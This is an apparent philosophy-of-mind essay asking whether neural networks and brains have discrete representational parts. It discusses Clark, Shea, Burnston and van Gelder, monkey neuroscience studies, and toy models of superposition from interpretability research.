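The philosopher Andy Clark defended belief against Ramsey and colleagues. Stich reports that Clark rejected propositional modularity but still held that an individual belief can have effects of its own, even in a network whose storage is distributed and superposed. Cluster analysis, which Clark discusses as a way of explaining how networks work, suggests how this could be true. Suppose that Inspector Clouseau's thoughts about the closed hotel and the cancelled train put his network into different regions of activation space. Although both thoughts depend on the same weights, we could find out which one he used by recording the network's activity while he listened to the butler.

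NETtalk gives only limited support to this idea. When its activity falls in the vowel region, we might say that the network takes the current letter to be a vowel. That would be a momentary judgement about one letter, whereas Clouseau held his belief about the hotel before the butler spoke.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defended a different account of what the units do in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He held that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts we consciously use to describe a task. Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, replied that if such models could cover a broad range of psychology, radical conclusions about folk psychology would follow. In *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology* (1995), Smolensky defended higher-level predicates that could apply to networks with different weights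 and still support predictions.

The four-weight network from the first section illustrates what such a predicate might be like. It outputs 1 for the input a1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. Any four weights that add up to 2 will do this, so we can describe infinitely many networks without an open-ended list. We can also use the description to make predictions. If the squares of the weights add up to no more than 4, the network will give a positive output for every input less than ½ away from a1, including inputs that nobody has tried. A critic could object that "the weights add up to 2" merely restates the disposition to output 1 for a1. The corresponding condition would also be much harder to write down for a network with hidden layers.

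Stich remained unconvinced by attempts to defend the existence of beliefs. In *Associative Engines*, Clark denies that common sense treats beliefs as straightforward causes, but he requires a believer to be able to recognise past mistakes in applying a concept and to be capable of conscious experiences involving it. In his review of the book, *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), Stich objects that his cat would probably fail the first requirement, and that philosophers can't discover from the armchair what ordinary people think. He also doubts that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them, and refers to his and Ted Warfield's reply to Clark and Smolensky.

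Stich's other questions, about which features of a network represent things and what they represent, bear more directly on whether networks have representational parts. Patterns of activity change gradually during training, so it isn't clear when they begin to represent anything, or whether they do so more and more as the network improves. Clark also doesn't explain when a pattern would misrepresent something.

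Two of Clark's own examples make the problem harder. In a network of Smolensky's, the pattern for coffee varies with the situation the coffee is in. In Jeffrey Elman's network, which predicts the next word in a sentence, every occurrence of a word has a different pattern. If a representation is one exact pattern, these networks hardly ever use the same representation twice.

### Content from position in the space

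According to Paul Churchland's *state-space semantics*, what a pattern represents depends at least partly on how near it lies to other patterns in the same space. The pattern for *dog* would lie closer to the one for *cat* than to the one for *lorry*. Churchland is also an eliminativist about folk psychology, so accepting patterns as representations doesn't commit anyone to the existence of beliefs.

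Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that brains differ in the number and connections of their neurons, and that it is hard to see how to compare positions in spaces with different dimensions. But we can compare distances within each space. Suppose that one network has two hidden units and another has three, with these patterns:

| Content | Two hidden units | Three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
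| dog | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) |
| cat | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) |
| lorry | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) |

In both networks, dog is 0.2 from cat and 1.0 from lorry, and cat is 0.85 from lorry. The arrangement is the same even though the points have different numbers of coordinates. Churchland appealed to work by Laakso and Cottrell, who found that networks with different structures, trained on the same task, develop strongly similar patterns by measures like this. Neuroscientists compare brains in much the same way. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes a study in which brain responses to pictures were grouped similarly in humans and macaques, and the main division was between living and non-living things.

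Fodor and Lepore's other objection is harder to answer. A theory of meaning has to specify what a representation refers to, and similarity alone doesn't seem to determine this. In the example, an apple, a pear and a spanner could produce the same three distances. Calvo Garzón adds that two people know different things about their grandmothers, so if everything they know affects the distances, their patterns for *grandmother* may not be similar at all. Distances can therefore show that two networks organise their inputs in similar ways, but something else has to connect the patterns to dogs and lorries.

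### Shea's refinement

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, identifies the vehicles before asking about their content. He thinks many interpretations of networks failed because they treated single hidden units as the basic vehicles. A hidden unit often responds to a disorderly mixture of inputs, so its content on this approach is a long list of alternatives joined by "or". On this approach, adding or removing a unit also changes the content of every pattern. Shea proposes instead that the vehicles are clusters of nearby points that correct training examples produce in the activation space of a hidden layer.

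Shea's proposal has a modest and a radical version. In the modest version, the centre of each cluster is a basic vehicle, and other patterns get their content as combinations of these centres. In the radical version, all patterns within a cluster count as the same vehicle, much as a computer treats a range of voltages as a 1. The radical version helps with Elman's network, where each occurrence of a word produces a different pattern, but the patterns cluster into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into animate and inanimate.

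Shea's case for giving clusters content depends on how networks deal with new examples. A new example has an input code that the network has never met, yet its hidden activity often falls into an existing cluster, and the network goes on to classify it correctly. Shea argues that the best explanation is that the new example shares a relevant property with the old ones, and that the network keeps track of this property by means of the cluster. The cluster's content is then, roughly, that the present example has that property. More exactly, it must be a property that

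- the examples in the cluster have in common,
- distinguishes them from the examples in other clusters, and
- is causally or constitutively relevant to what the output units represent.

For NETtalk, the content might be "this is a vowel". If the "y" in an unfamiliar word such as "hymn" produced activity in a consonant cluster, the hidden layer would misrepresent it. The output would usually be wrong too, although it could be right by luck. The possibility of misrepresentation answers Stich's question about error. The view also explains how a network can fail after forming a useful grouping around the wrong property. In a much-repeated story, which the researchers never published, a network learned to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks but failed completely on a new batch. The tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network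 had learned to detect the difference in light.

The cluster view also explains learning better. All of NETtalk's 80 hidden units exist before training starts, so if single units were the vehicles, training could give them new contents but could not produce new vehicles. Clusters can form during training. At first the weights are random, and nothing makes the points for different vowels lie close together. As training adjusts the weights, the points for inputs that need similar treatment move closer, and a new vehicle forms. Shea allows that clusters can have vague boundaries, so there may be no exact moment when the network begins to represent vowels, and this seems an acceptable answer to Stich.

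Some of the resulting groups match categories that nobody supplied. Shea describes a network built by Geoffrey Hinton that learned to answer questions about family relationships. Its hidden layer became sensitive to age and nationality, although its training inputs stated neither.

Clusters get their content from the outputs, and in a trained network the outputs mean what the trainers intended. Shea says that each of NETtalk's output units stands for one phoneme. Each actually stands for a feature that several phonemes share, but this doesn't affect his argument. He accepts that the contents of hidden clusters are derivative. His later theory, which Daniel Burnston has criticised, is more general.

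The argument that clusters are the right groups is less secure. Shea points out that nearby points are similar inputs to the next layer, and that only nearness ensures similar treatment whatever the weights are. But a trained network has particular weights. Suppose two hidden units feed an output unit through weights of 10 and 0. The points (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) are 1 apart, yet both contribute 5 to the output unit. The points (0.5, 0) and (0.7, 0) are only 0.2 apart, but they contribute 5 and 7. Cluster analysis would group the second pair, even though the output unit treats the first pair as identical. Shea acknowledges that a layer can bring distant points together. So finding a cluster doesn't establish that the rest of the network uses it. We would also have to move the activity from one cluster to another and see what the network does.

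Shea also needs to exclude contents such as "red or blue or green or yellow", which a cluster of red examples would satisfy. He does this by allowing only properties that can figure in natural laws or causal explanations, and says every theory of content needs some such distinction. This is fair, but it means his theory presupposes a distinction between projectible and unprojectible descriptions rather than providing one.

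Shea argues against eliminativism that the contents of clusters are likely to be familiar properties, such as being a vowel, though he adds that this needs more empirical work. Even if he is right, a cluster with familiar content need not be a separate belief. A cluster in Network A might contain several true sentences, and its content would be some property that those sentences share rather than the belief that dogs have fur.

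### Do learned patterns do the job of representations?

Poldrack argues that the states of both brains and modern networks meet Ramsey's job description challenge. His main example is the convolutional network, an image-recognition system in which units in early layers respond to small patches of an image and later layers combine these responses. Some units in one such network seem to detect floppy ears or dog faces.

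Poldrack concedes that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it. Pancreatic cells respond to blood sugar, but few philosophers would say they represent it. He thinks visual networks do more because the order of their layers reflects the structure of the visual world, in which simple parts make up complex objects. As evidence that this organisation matters, he cites experiments in which activity in such networks predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems, with early layers matching early regions and later layers matching later ones. Researchers have also used a network to design images that made particular neurons fire much more strongly than any available natural image did.

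A representation should also be able to work when its object is absent. Poldrack cites work in which experimenters stimulated selected cells in a mouse's visual cortex and made the mouse behave as if it saw something that wasn't there. This is good evidence that the activity itself has the relevant effects. The corresponding experiment in an artificial network would be to set the hidden activity by hand.

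Poldrack's example of misrepresentation is a picture of a panda, altered imperceptibly so that a network classifies it as a gibbon. Since we know the network was trained to reduce classification errors, we can call this output a mistake without deciding whether the state means "gibbon" or "gibbon or altered panda". But this leaves open whether an earlier pattern was also mistaken, because the training objective gives no separate standard for the hidden layers. Shea's theory tries to supply such a standard.

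Poldrack also argues that any system that behaves intelligently must contain representations. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so there are 256 to the power of about 1.5 million possible images of that size. No system could store an answer for every one, so an intelligent system has to exploit regularities in the world. Poldrack concludes that it needs inner states that reflect the world's structure.

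This argues strongly against a giant table of answers, but less strongly for representational parts. Network A classified "Cats have legs" correctly without having an entry for it. Someone who thinks the network represents only as a whole can accept that its weights capture regularities but deny that any part stands for one of them. Poldrack's experiments on particular neurons and patterns are better evidence for representational parts than his argument that intelligence requires representations.

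### What carries knowledge that the network isn't using

A pattern of activation lasts only while the network is processing something. When NETtalk is processing the word "phone", it has no pattern of activation for the "a" in "have", although it can still pronounce "have". For the same reason, Ramsey and colleagues denied that such patterns could be beliefs.

One could accept that unused knowledge has no vehicle. The network would then produce each representation when it is needed, and between uses would have only the ability to produce it. This position is consistent, but it gives up stored representations, which were the subject of the dispute about memory.

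Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie hold that the weights are representations too. *Form and Content in Mental Representation* (Simms 2004), a thesis they supervised, explains their idea by comparing the weights to a map. The whole map is always present. When an input arrives, the network applies the map to it, and the resulting pattern of activity is like an arrow marking "you are here".

For this to be more than a metaphor, the weights must resemble what they represent. O'Brien and Opie look at a hidden unit's *fan-in*, the set of weights leading into it. In NETtalk, each fan-in has 203 weights. They claim that, in a network that distinguishes colours, each fan-in resembles one category of light waves. Such a resemblance could affect how the unit responds, because among inputs of equal length, its weighted sum is greatest for the one with the same shape as its weights.

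Superposed storage makes the resemblance harder to interpret. The four-weight network has a single fan-in, (0, 1, 0, 1), which stores responses to both a1 and a2. It points 45 degrees away from a1 and 135 degrees from a2. Among inputs of length 1, it most resembles (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2, which also produces the largest output, about 1.41. If weights represent whatever they most resemble, these weights represent a pattern the network was never trained on.

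Other doubts concern whether weights function as representations at all. John Haugeland asked why we should regard them as anything more than complex dispositions, like a reflex or an allergy. Ramsey argues that a system follows rules only if it can apply different rules at different times. A network processes every input with the same weights, so no part of them serves as the rule for a particular occasion. On Martin Davies's less demanding condition, a system knows a rule if one component handles every input of the relevant kind, but Simms doubts that superposed weights would meet even this condition.

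Simms replies that Ramsey's objection is aimed at rules, and that a map doesn't have to work one rule at a time. Haugeland himself suggests a way weights might represent things. No two views of a friend's face are exactly alike, but they are all views of something lasting in the world. A network that has adjusted to this lasting feature, though no single view contains it, might represent it through whatever lets the network recognise the face. Simms still thinks that maps made of weights would be hard to combine in reasoning, and concludes that a mind may need several kinds of representation.

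The comparison with a map may well justify saying that the weights as a whole represent the network's subject matter. It gives less support to the claim that the weights have representational parts. We can erase one town from a paper map without changing the others, but removing one memory from the four-weight network meant changing all four weights.

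## The view that the carriers of content are real but are not parts

Several philosophers deny that each representation needs a piece of the network to itself. If they are right, the fact that one memory takes up all four weights doesn't count against stored representations. They think brains and networks contain vehicles of content, so they reject the view that only the whole system represents. But they also think we won't find these vehicles by looking for one part per content.

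### Superposition as the essence of distribution

Connectionists used "distributed" in several ways. On the weakest definition, a representation is distributed if it uses many units. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter, points out that this definition would include a mental image spread over a large area of the brain, which is not what connectionists mean. Van Gelder therefore proposed a stronger condition in 1991. Two contents are *superposed* if the same resources represent both, and a representation is distributed if its contents are superposed. The resources can be a set of units that holds different items as different patterns of activity, or a set of weights that holds many associations at once.

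Van Gelder had already concluded in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), that a distributed scheme produces a single point that represents many contents at once. For example, the weights (0, 1, 0, 1) are one point in the space of possible settings for four weights, and they store both pairs.

Ordinary representations have separate parts for separate contents. If I write two sentences on a sheet of paper, each has its own ink. If I tear a photograph in half, each half shows its own part of the scene. In both cases we can ask which piece carries which content. In a fully superposed scheme that question has no answer, because every content uses all the pieces. Van Gelder concluded that distributed schemes are a distinct kind, incompatible with symbols and images as cognitive scientists usually define them. He also warned against assuming that representations have the properties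 of their contents. That dogs have fur and that cats have paws are separate facts, but a network need not have a separate state for each.

Other connectionists were more conciliatory. Hinton and his colleagues (1986) said it would be wrong to see distributed representations as an alternative to schemes such as semantic networks. In *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990), however, van Gelder opposed the idea that distribution is only a way of implementing symbols.

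LibreTexts raises a good objection to his definition. In a semantic network, the concepts of a dog and a cat may share one node for *has fur*. They are then partly superposed under his definition, even though a semantic network is a standard example of a symbolic scheme. But the shared node has a content of its own, whereas nobody can say what the second weight in (0, 1, 0, 1) stands for. Sharing therefore threatens the idea of representational parts only if the shared resources have no contents of their own. Anthropic, an AI company, similarly distinguishes "composition" from "superposition" within distributed representation, though it uses "superposition" in the interpretability sense.

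Superposition also comes in degrees, as van Gelder acknowledged. Some resources may help to carry every content and others only a few. LibreTexts describes an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network on a logic problem and made damaged versions, each missing one of its 16 hidden units. The more local the role of the missing unit, the more severe and specific the damage. So we can't assume that every neural network is fully superposed.

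Van Gelder later had doubts. In an encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, he allowed that the essence of distributed representation might be a different property, and referred to a suggestion by John Haugeland.

### What a distributed representation could be about

In "Representational Genera", Haugeland asks whether distributed representation is a *genus*, or basic kind, alongside language-like and picture-like representation. Martin Roth explains his approach in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. On the usual account, a sentence describing a dog can have the same content as a picture of the dog, and the two differ only in how they relate to that content. Haugeland argues that the contents themselves differ.

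The sentence "The Earth is round" picks out an object and one of its properties, whereas a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background represents only a pattern of light and dark from some point of view. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true, but the silhouette would be wrong. For this reason, Haugeland thinks that translating between genera takes "wits". Someone who says from the silhouette that the Earth is round has used background knowledge to add content that wasn't in the picture. Photographing a written description doesn't avoid the need for this knowledge, because the photograph only records the description and has a different content.

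If distributed representation is another genus, its contents may not be sentence-like. Ramsey and colleagues' failure to find "Dogs have fur" inside Network A would then be no more surprising than a failure to find that sentence in a photograph of a dog. We would also have to treat any label on a network's inner state as a translation to which the labeler has contributed something.

This is hard to apply to Network A, however. Its inputs and outputs have sentence-like contents, at least as its trainers interpret them, and it turns one into the other through four hidden units that presumably have no wits. So perhaps its hidden patterns are closer to sentences than Haugeland's picture suggests, or perhaps the trainers supply the wits when they read the output.

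The argument also depends on what "content" means. In a footnote added in 1997, Haugeland says he means the object itself, as the representation represents it to be. A reader of Roth's post replied that if content is only the objects and properties referred to, a sentence and a picture can share it after all. Sprevak and Fallon warn in *Intro to the Symposium* that applying assumptions about writing and pictures to representations inside brains and AI systems creates difficulties. Haugeland gives us a reason not to expect sentences inside a network, but we need evidence from actual systems to know what to expect instead.

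### Algorithmic homuncularism

Burnston (2021), in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, looks for this evidence in recordings from monkeys' brains. He argues against a view that he calls *algorithmic homuncularism*. It has two commitments:

- *Injective mapping*: each content in the algorithm has its own vehicle, which is physically and functionally distinct from the vehicles of the other contents.
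- *Causal isomorphism*: each step of the algorithm corresponds to a particular causal relation between those distinct vehicles.

A simple till would satisfy both if one component held the price, another held the tax, and these two determined the total held by a third.

Burnston thinks this view is widespread, and finds a clear statement of it in Nicholas Shea's 2018 book. According to Shea, a vehicle has content because it stands in an *exploitable relation* to something in the environment. It might correlate with that thing, or a set of vehicles might mirror the structure of some domain. The relation must also help the system perform a task it has acquired through evolution, design or learning. Burnston accepts all of this, along with what Shea calls *vehicle realism*, the claim that there are physical parts and processes to which we can justifiably assign contents, as long as we understand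 "parts" loosely.

They disagree about how the vehicles are organised. Shea writes that an explanatory algorithm "will generally have different contents at different stages". His reason is that many processes could produce the same behaviour, and a realist has to say which one the system uses. We would know which one if we could find the vehicle for each content and trace how the vehicles affect one another. Martínez's (2025) encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation* likewise introduces representations as entities "localized somewhere within" a cognitive system.

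### Neurons that respond to several things at once

Researchers usually find out what a neuron represents by varying something in an experiment and checking whether the neuron's firing rate changes with it. But many neurons show *mixed selectivity*: several variables independently affect their firing. In an invented example, two neurons respond to moving, coloured dots. We score rightward motion as 2 and leftward motion as −2, red as 1 and green as −1. Relative to its average, neuron 1's activity is motion plus colour, and neuron 2's is motion minus colour.

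| Stimulus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| right, red | 3 | 1 |
| right, green | 1 | 3 |
| left, red | −1 | −3 |
| left, green | −3 | −1 |

Each neuron's activity depends on both motion and colour, so neither is a motion detector or a colour detector. But we can recover each variable from the pair. Adding their activities gives 4 for every rightward stimulus and −4 for every leftward one, whatever the colour. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2 for red and −2 for green, whatever the motion.

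With hundreds of neurons, researchers need a systematic way to find such combinations. *Principal components analysis* looks for the directions in activation space along which the recordings vary most. It starts from a table of how much each neuron varies and how much each pair of neurons varies together. For our two neurons, each variance is 5 and the covariance is 3:

C = [[5, 3], [3, 5]]

The components are the eigenvectors of this table, the directions it stretches without turning. The variance is 8 along the first, (1, 1), and 2 along the second, (1, −1), so the first component accounts for 80 per cent of the variation. Here the first component happens to match motion and the second matches colour, even though the analysis used no information about the stimuli. In real recordings, the first few components often account for most of the variation across a large population.

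*Linear discriminant analysis* does use such information. Researchers label each recording with its category, and the method calculates the direction that best separates the categories. If we labelled each of our four stimuli as red or not red, the result would be (1, −1). We could then use that direction to classify a new recording.

Burnston argues that these methods are more than a convenience. They describe each state by its position in a space that researchers derive from the whole population, and we can tell the variables apart only in that space.

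### Choosing between rewards

Burnston's first case comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is active when animals choose between rewards. Some of its cells respond to the available options and their values, and others respond to the *chosen value*, the value of whatever the animal picks. These findings suggest a two-stage algorithm in which the brain first represents the options and their values and then compares them to arrive at a chosen value.

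Hunt and colleagues (2015) tested part of this account. Monkeys chose between two options, each with a reward and a drawback, such as a delay. The researchers recorded single cells and the overall electrical rhythm of the population, and applied principal components analysis mainly to the rhythm. The first component followed the strength of the signal, and the second followed how quickly it rose. On high-value trials the signal rose faster and the monkeys responded sooner. Once the researchers accounted for the second component, chosen value explained nothing more about single-cell responses. They suggested that the apparent signal for chosen value was a by-product of how fast the whole population moved towards a decision.

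One could reply that the population represents chosen value by how fast its activity rises. Burnston answers that a correlation is not enough for the two-stage account, which needs a separate representation that arises at one stage and then acts on the next. This seems right, but it makes the result an argument against the second stage, not against representations of value. Burnston also reports that the values of particular options still helped to explain the cells' responses after the same correction.

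For those, he turns to Rich and Wallis (2016), who taught monkeys which rewards went with four pictures. On each trial the monkeys saw two of the pictures and chose one by looking at it. Rich and Wallis used linear discriminant analysis to tell which picture's value the neural population was reflecting at each moment. The population switched between the two available options, and the analysis never identified a picture that wasn't on offer. The population switched more often when the values were close, and the monkeys took longer to choose when it switched more. Rich and Wallis interpreted the switching as deliberation.

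Burnston uses this experiment to argue that the comparison continues until the choice is made, rather than happening at a particular stage. But the experiment also gives some support to the view that there are representational parts. The two values share a population of cells, but they alternate, with one active while the other is idle. Ramsey and colleagues thought superposed networks could not have this kind of separate activity.

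### One population and two tasks

The second case, a study by Mante and colleagues (2013), is harder for anyone who wants to divide the system into parts. Monkeys watched a field of moving dots. The experimenters varied how many dots moved in the same direction and, independently, the proportion of each colour. On each trial, a cue indicated whether to respond to motion or colour, and the monkey answered by looking to one side or the other. The same stimulus could therefore require opposite answers.

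Mante and colleagues recorded cells across the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in flexible behaviour. The great majority responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and choice. The researchers kept the first 12 principal components and found the combination of these that best captured each of the four variables. This gave them four axes along which they could follow the population's activity during a trial.

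On motion trials, the direction of the dots moved the population's activity along the choice axis towards the correct answer. Colour still affected the activity but didn't push it towards either answer. On colour trials the roles were reversed. So the prefrontal cortex was not simply blocking the irrelevant information.

To find out how this could work, the researchers built an artificial network whose units fed back into one another and each received all the inputs. They trained it using only feedback on whether its choice was correct, not on how to reach that choice. They then gave the trained network brief pulses of motion or colour. In the motion context, a pulse of colour pushed the network off course, but it returned to where it had been when the pulse ended. A pulse of motion moved it closer to a choice, and it stayed there. In the colour context, the opposite happened. The context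 cue put the network on one of two *line attractors*, which are paths that the network tends to return to after a disturbance. Both run parallel to the choice axis, but only one kind of evidence can move the network lastingly along each.

Shea finds distinct vehicles in this study. One represents the context, and another has two dimensions of variation, for motion and colour. The system then turns these inputs into a one-dimensional state that drives the response. Burnston objects that this division is arbitrary. We could equally say that motion and colour have a vehicle each, or that a single vehicle has three dimensions. Since the cells are mixed, nothing about them favours one count over the others. Dividing the process in time is no easier, because the population always has some position on every axis and so never carries one content without the rest.

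The point about counting is convincing, but the point about time is less so. Before the dots appear, the population is at the centre of the choice axis, and moves away only as evidence comes in. Being at the centre seems a reasonable way for a choice not yet to be represented. A till's total also reads zero until someone enters a price, and the till still calculates in stages.

Shea replies to the charge of arbitrariness that lumping context and input together would be less explanatory, because it would hide how the system performs the task. Burnston thinks this supports only what he calls *algorithmic coherence*, meaning that parts of the activity correlate with quantities in the algorithm. One might also treat the whole population as a single step in a larger algorithm that runs across brain areas. Burnston replies that mixed selectivity is common in other areas too, and that this move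 leaves much of the interesting work unexplained. Shea seems to have conceded something already, though, since a vehicle that varies along two dimensions need not consist of separate cells for each.

### Is a separate influence a part under another name?

Burnston still holds that vehicles of content are real. He proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each content has a distinct effect on how the system's activity unfolds, and these effects together enable the system to perform its task. Motion and colour meet this condition in Mante and colleagues' study, even though they affect the same cells.

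A defender of parts can say that Burnston has found representational parts, because a part must be distinguishable and have its own causal role but doesn't need its own location. In the invented example, a red stimulus moving right produces the state (3, 1). If we subtract colour's contribution, (1, −1), we get (2, 2), which is what motion would produce alone. The subtraction changes the activity of both neurons but removes only the content about colour. Components that we can add and remove separately seem to meet any reasonable requirement for being a part.

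Burnston could answer that we can divide a north-easterly walk into northward and eastward components, but the walker took only one walk, and we could have chosen other axes. The axes for motion and colour stand out because the experimenters already knew the task, and the activity alone may not reveal them. If motion affected our two neurons only as strongly as colour does, both variances would be 2 and the covariance would be 0, so every direction would be equally good as a first principal component. Mante and colleagues also constructed their four axes to be at right angles, so the right angles aren't a discovery about the brain. A push along the colour axis leads to a choice in one context and fades in the other, which suggests that the axis's role depends on how the whole population is organised at the time.

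This last consideration doesn't rule out parts. A car's engine turns the wheels only when the car is in gear, but it is still part of the car. The pulses provide better evidence than the recordings, because the experimenters changed one input while the network was running and saw a specific effect. For a task with a few known variables, the separate influences look to me like parts in every sense except location. The comparison with a walk is stronger for a network that has learned thousands of things, because nobody has a list of its variables from which to derive the axes.

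A more basic doubt is whether Burnston's vehicles represent anything. Sprevak and Fallon report a recent argument by John Krakauer and William Ramsey that neuroscientists could explain and predict just as much by calling such states *causal mediators*, links between stimulus and response with no content. Burnston's definition seems open to this objection, since a chain of relays could also give two inputs distinct effects and perform a useful task. He tries to meet Ramsey's job description challenge by pointing out that the population's activity systematically mirrors changes in the task, so that the whole population has a structure matching the task's. Against such claims, Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that nobody has observed structural representations in neuronal activity at any scale.

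Burnston claims only a limited realism. The vehicles he describes are closely tied to what is happening in the environment, and he says one could accept that they exist while doubting that brains contain anything with the precise, sentence-like content of a belief. So even if he is right about the monkeys, we can't conclude that Network A contains a vehicle for "Dogs have fur".

### Many kinds of vehicle

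Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* (2026) applies a similarly flexible approach to large language models. He assumes that these models come to represent things, and asks what the vehicles are and what *format* they have, meaning how they are organised to carry content. He argues that neither question needs a single answer. A model's weights may store some contents while its temporary activations carry others, and the vehicles may include directions in activation space.

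His most distinctive candidate is a relation between activations. Transformers, a common type of language model, contain *attention heads*, components that compare the vectors for different pieces of a text to determine which pieces should influence one another. They compare two vectors by taking their *dot product*, which multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results. Suppose three words have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), leaving out the learned adjustments a real head makes first. The first has a dot product of 0.8 with the second and 0 with the third, so the head links the first word more strongly to the second. Each dot product depends on both vectors together, and the head uses it to set the strength of the link.

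Mallory says a set of vehicles has an *analogue* structure if relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent. It becomes *structural* representation only when some operation uses those relations. He contrasts attention heads, which compare the vectors of separate words, with older recurrent networks, which compress the preceding text into one vector and have no such operation. Other vehicles are *nominal*, like the arbitrary numbers that some systems assign to pieces of text. In response to the philosopher Corey Maley, Mallory now also accepts that several vehicles can share one content. This would fit Elman's network, where the same word produces a different pattern each time.

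His pluralism does not let us find representations everywhere, because he requires that something in the network use the relation, and we can rule out candidates that fail this test. But if an attention head computes a relation at an identifiable place, and we could alter that relation to see what changes, the relation is again close to being a part. A variety of vehicles also does not imply that any of them is sophisticated. Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that the transformer design supports at best linear formats, whereas human language relies on richer ones.

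Shea has also moved towards considering whole systems. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), he argues that systems become more like agents as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and directing their behaviour at common purposes. Sprevak and Fallon take him to suggest that realists should perhaps ascribe an agent's representations all together rather than one at a time. Those who judge such descriptions by their usefulness already do this.

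Burnston has since gone further too, in a paper with Tomás Ryan in the same collection as Mallory's. Burnston and Ryan are responding to a debate about how neuroscientists should test for representations. Pohl and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things researchers can show about a neural response. It may be *sensitive* to a feature, *specific* to that feature, *invariant* to other features, or *functional*, meaning that the brain uses it downstream. Neuron 1 in the invented example is sensitive to motion, but not specific to motion or invariant to colour. The sum of the two neurons' activities is all three, though we would still have to show that something uses it.

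According to Sprevak and Fallon, Burnston and Ryan think that this debate rests on the mistaken assumption that single neurons encode information in their firing and that this is fundamental to representation. They propose that when we speak of neural representation, we posit *latent structures* that govern the behaviour of the whole organism. Such structures could take many physical forms, and in some of them the responses of single neurons would hardly matter.

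This allows for lasting knowledge, which passing activity can't account for, because a latent structure can persist while the organism isn't using it. However, we need some way to tell whether two latent structures govern two kinds of behaviour or one structure governs both. Mace complains in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that neuroscientists' accounts of vehicles are often loose and undertheorised, and the complaint seems fair here. If we could identify a latent structure only by the behaviour it governs, positing it would tell us little more than that the organism as a whole has certain abilities.

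## The view that superposition hides a set of discrete features

Many interpretability researchers think there is a list of the variables that matter in a network that has learned thousands of things, though nobody has found it yet. On their view, a layer's activity consists of features, each with its own direction in activation space. The layer has more features than units, so we can't identify the features by looking at one unit at a time. Shared units then become evidence for representational parts, since a network with more parts than units must use some units for more than one part.

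In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest that trained networks are noisy simulations of larger ones. In the imagined larger network, every feature has its own unit, and most units are inactive at any moment. The real network approximates the larger one with fewer units, which causes some interference between features.

This would explain why so many units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* illustrates how common such units are with a study in which researchers used the language model GPT-4 to explain the 307,000 units of an older model, GPT-2. The short explanations captured more than half of a unit's variation in only 5,203 cases. If several features share each unit, we should expect short explanations of single units to fail.

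### Three features in two dimensions

The first section described the smallest case, in which three features 120 degrees apart share two units. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−½, √3/2)
- blue: (−½, −√3/2)

The layer's activity is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activity with the feature's direction. A *rectifier*, or ReLU, then sets negative readings to zero.

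| Active features | Readings for red, green, blue | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| red at 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| red at 1, green at 1 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| red at 1, green at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

As the third row shows, a weak feature can disappear completely next to a strong one.

Sharing is worthwhile only if the features are rare enough. Suppose each feature is active at strength 1 with probability p, independently of the others. With sharing, the squared error is ½ when exactly two features are active, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), and 3 when all three are active, which has probability p³. The average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If red and green instead get a unit each and the network always outputs the average, p, for blue, the average error is p − p². Sharing has the smaller error when p is below one third.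 If each feature is active a tenth of the time, the errors are 0.0165 with sharing and 0.09 without it. If each is active half the time, they are 0.56 and 0.25, so it is better not to represent blue.

Elhage and colleagues think that most real features are rare enough for superposition to work. Most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King.

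Some of the errors in the table come from the way we read the features. If we know that at most two are active, we can subtract the lowest reading from the other two and multiply the results by two thirds. In the third row this gives the correct strengths, 1 for red and 0.4 for green. But no method works if all three can be active because, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, a dark red with strengths (⅓, 0, 0) produces the same activity as a salmon pink with strengths (1, ⅔, ⅔).

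### What the toy models learned

Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They generated inputs in which every entry was the strength of one feature. Each entry was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the input x into a smaller layer h and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

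Column i of W is the direction of feature i, Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, and b is a list of biases. Training reduced the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers gave to feature i. They also trained a version without the rectifier.

With 20 features and five hidden units, the version without a rectifier always stored only the five most important features, at right angles to one another. The version with a rectifier did the same when all the features were always active. As features became rarer, it began to store more than five, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions. In a smaller network with five features and two hidden units, the four most important features formed two pairs pointing in opposite directions when each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, and all five formed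 a pentagon when each was absent 90 per cent of the time.

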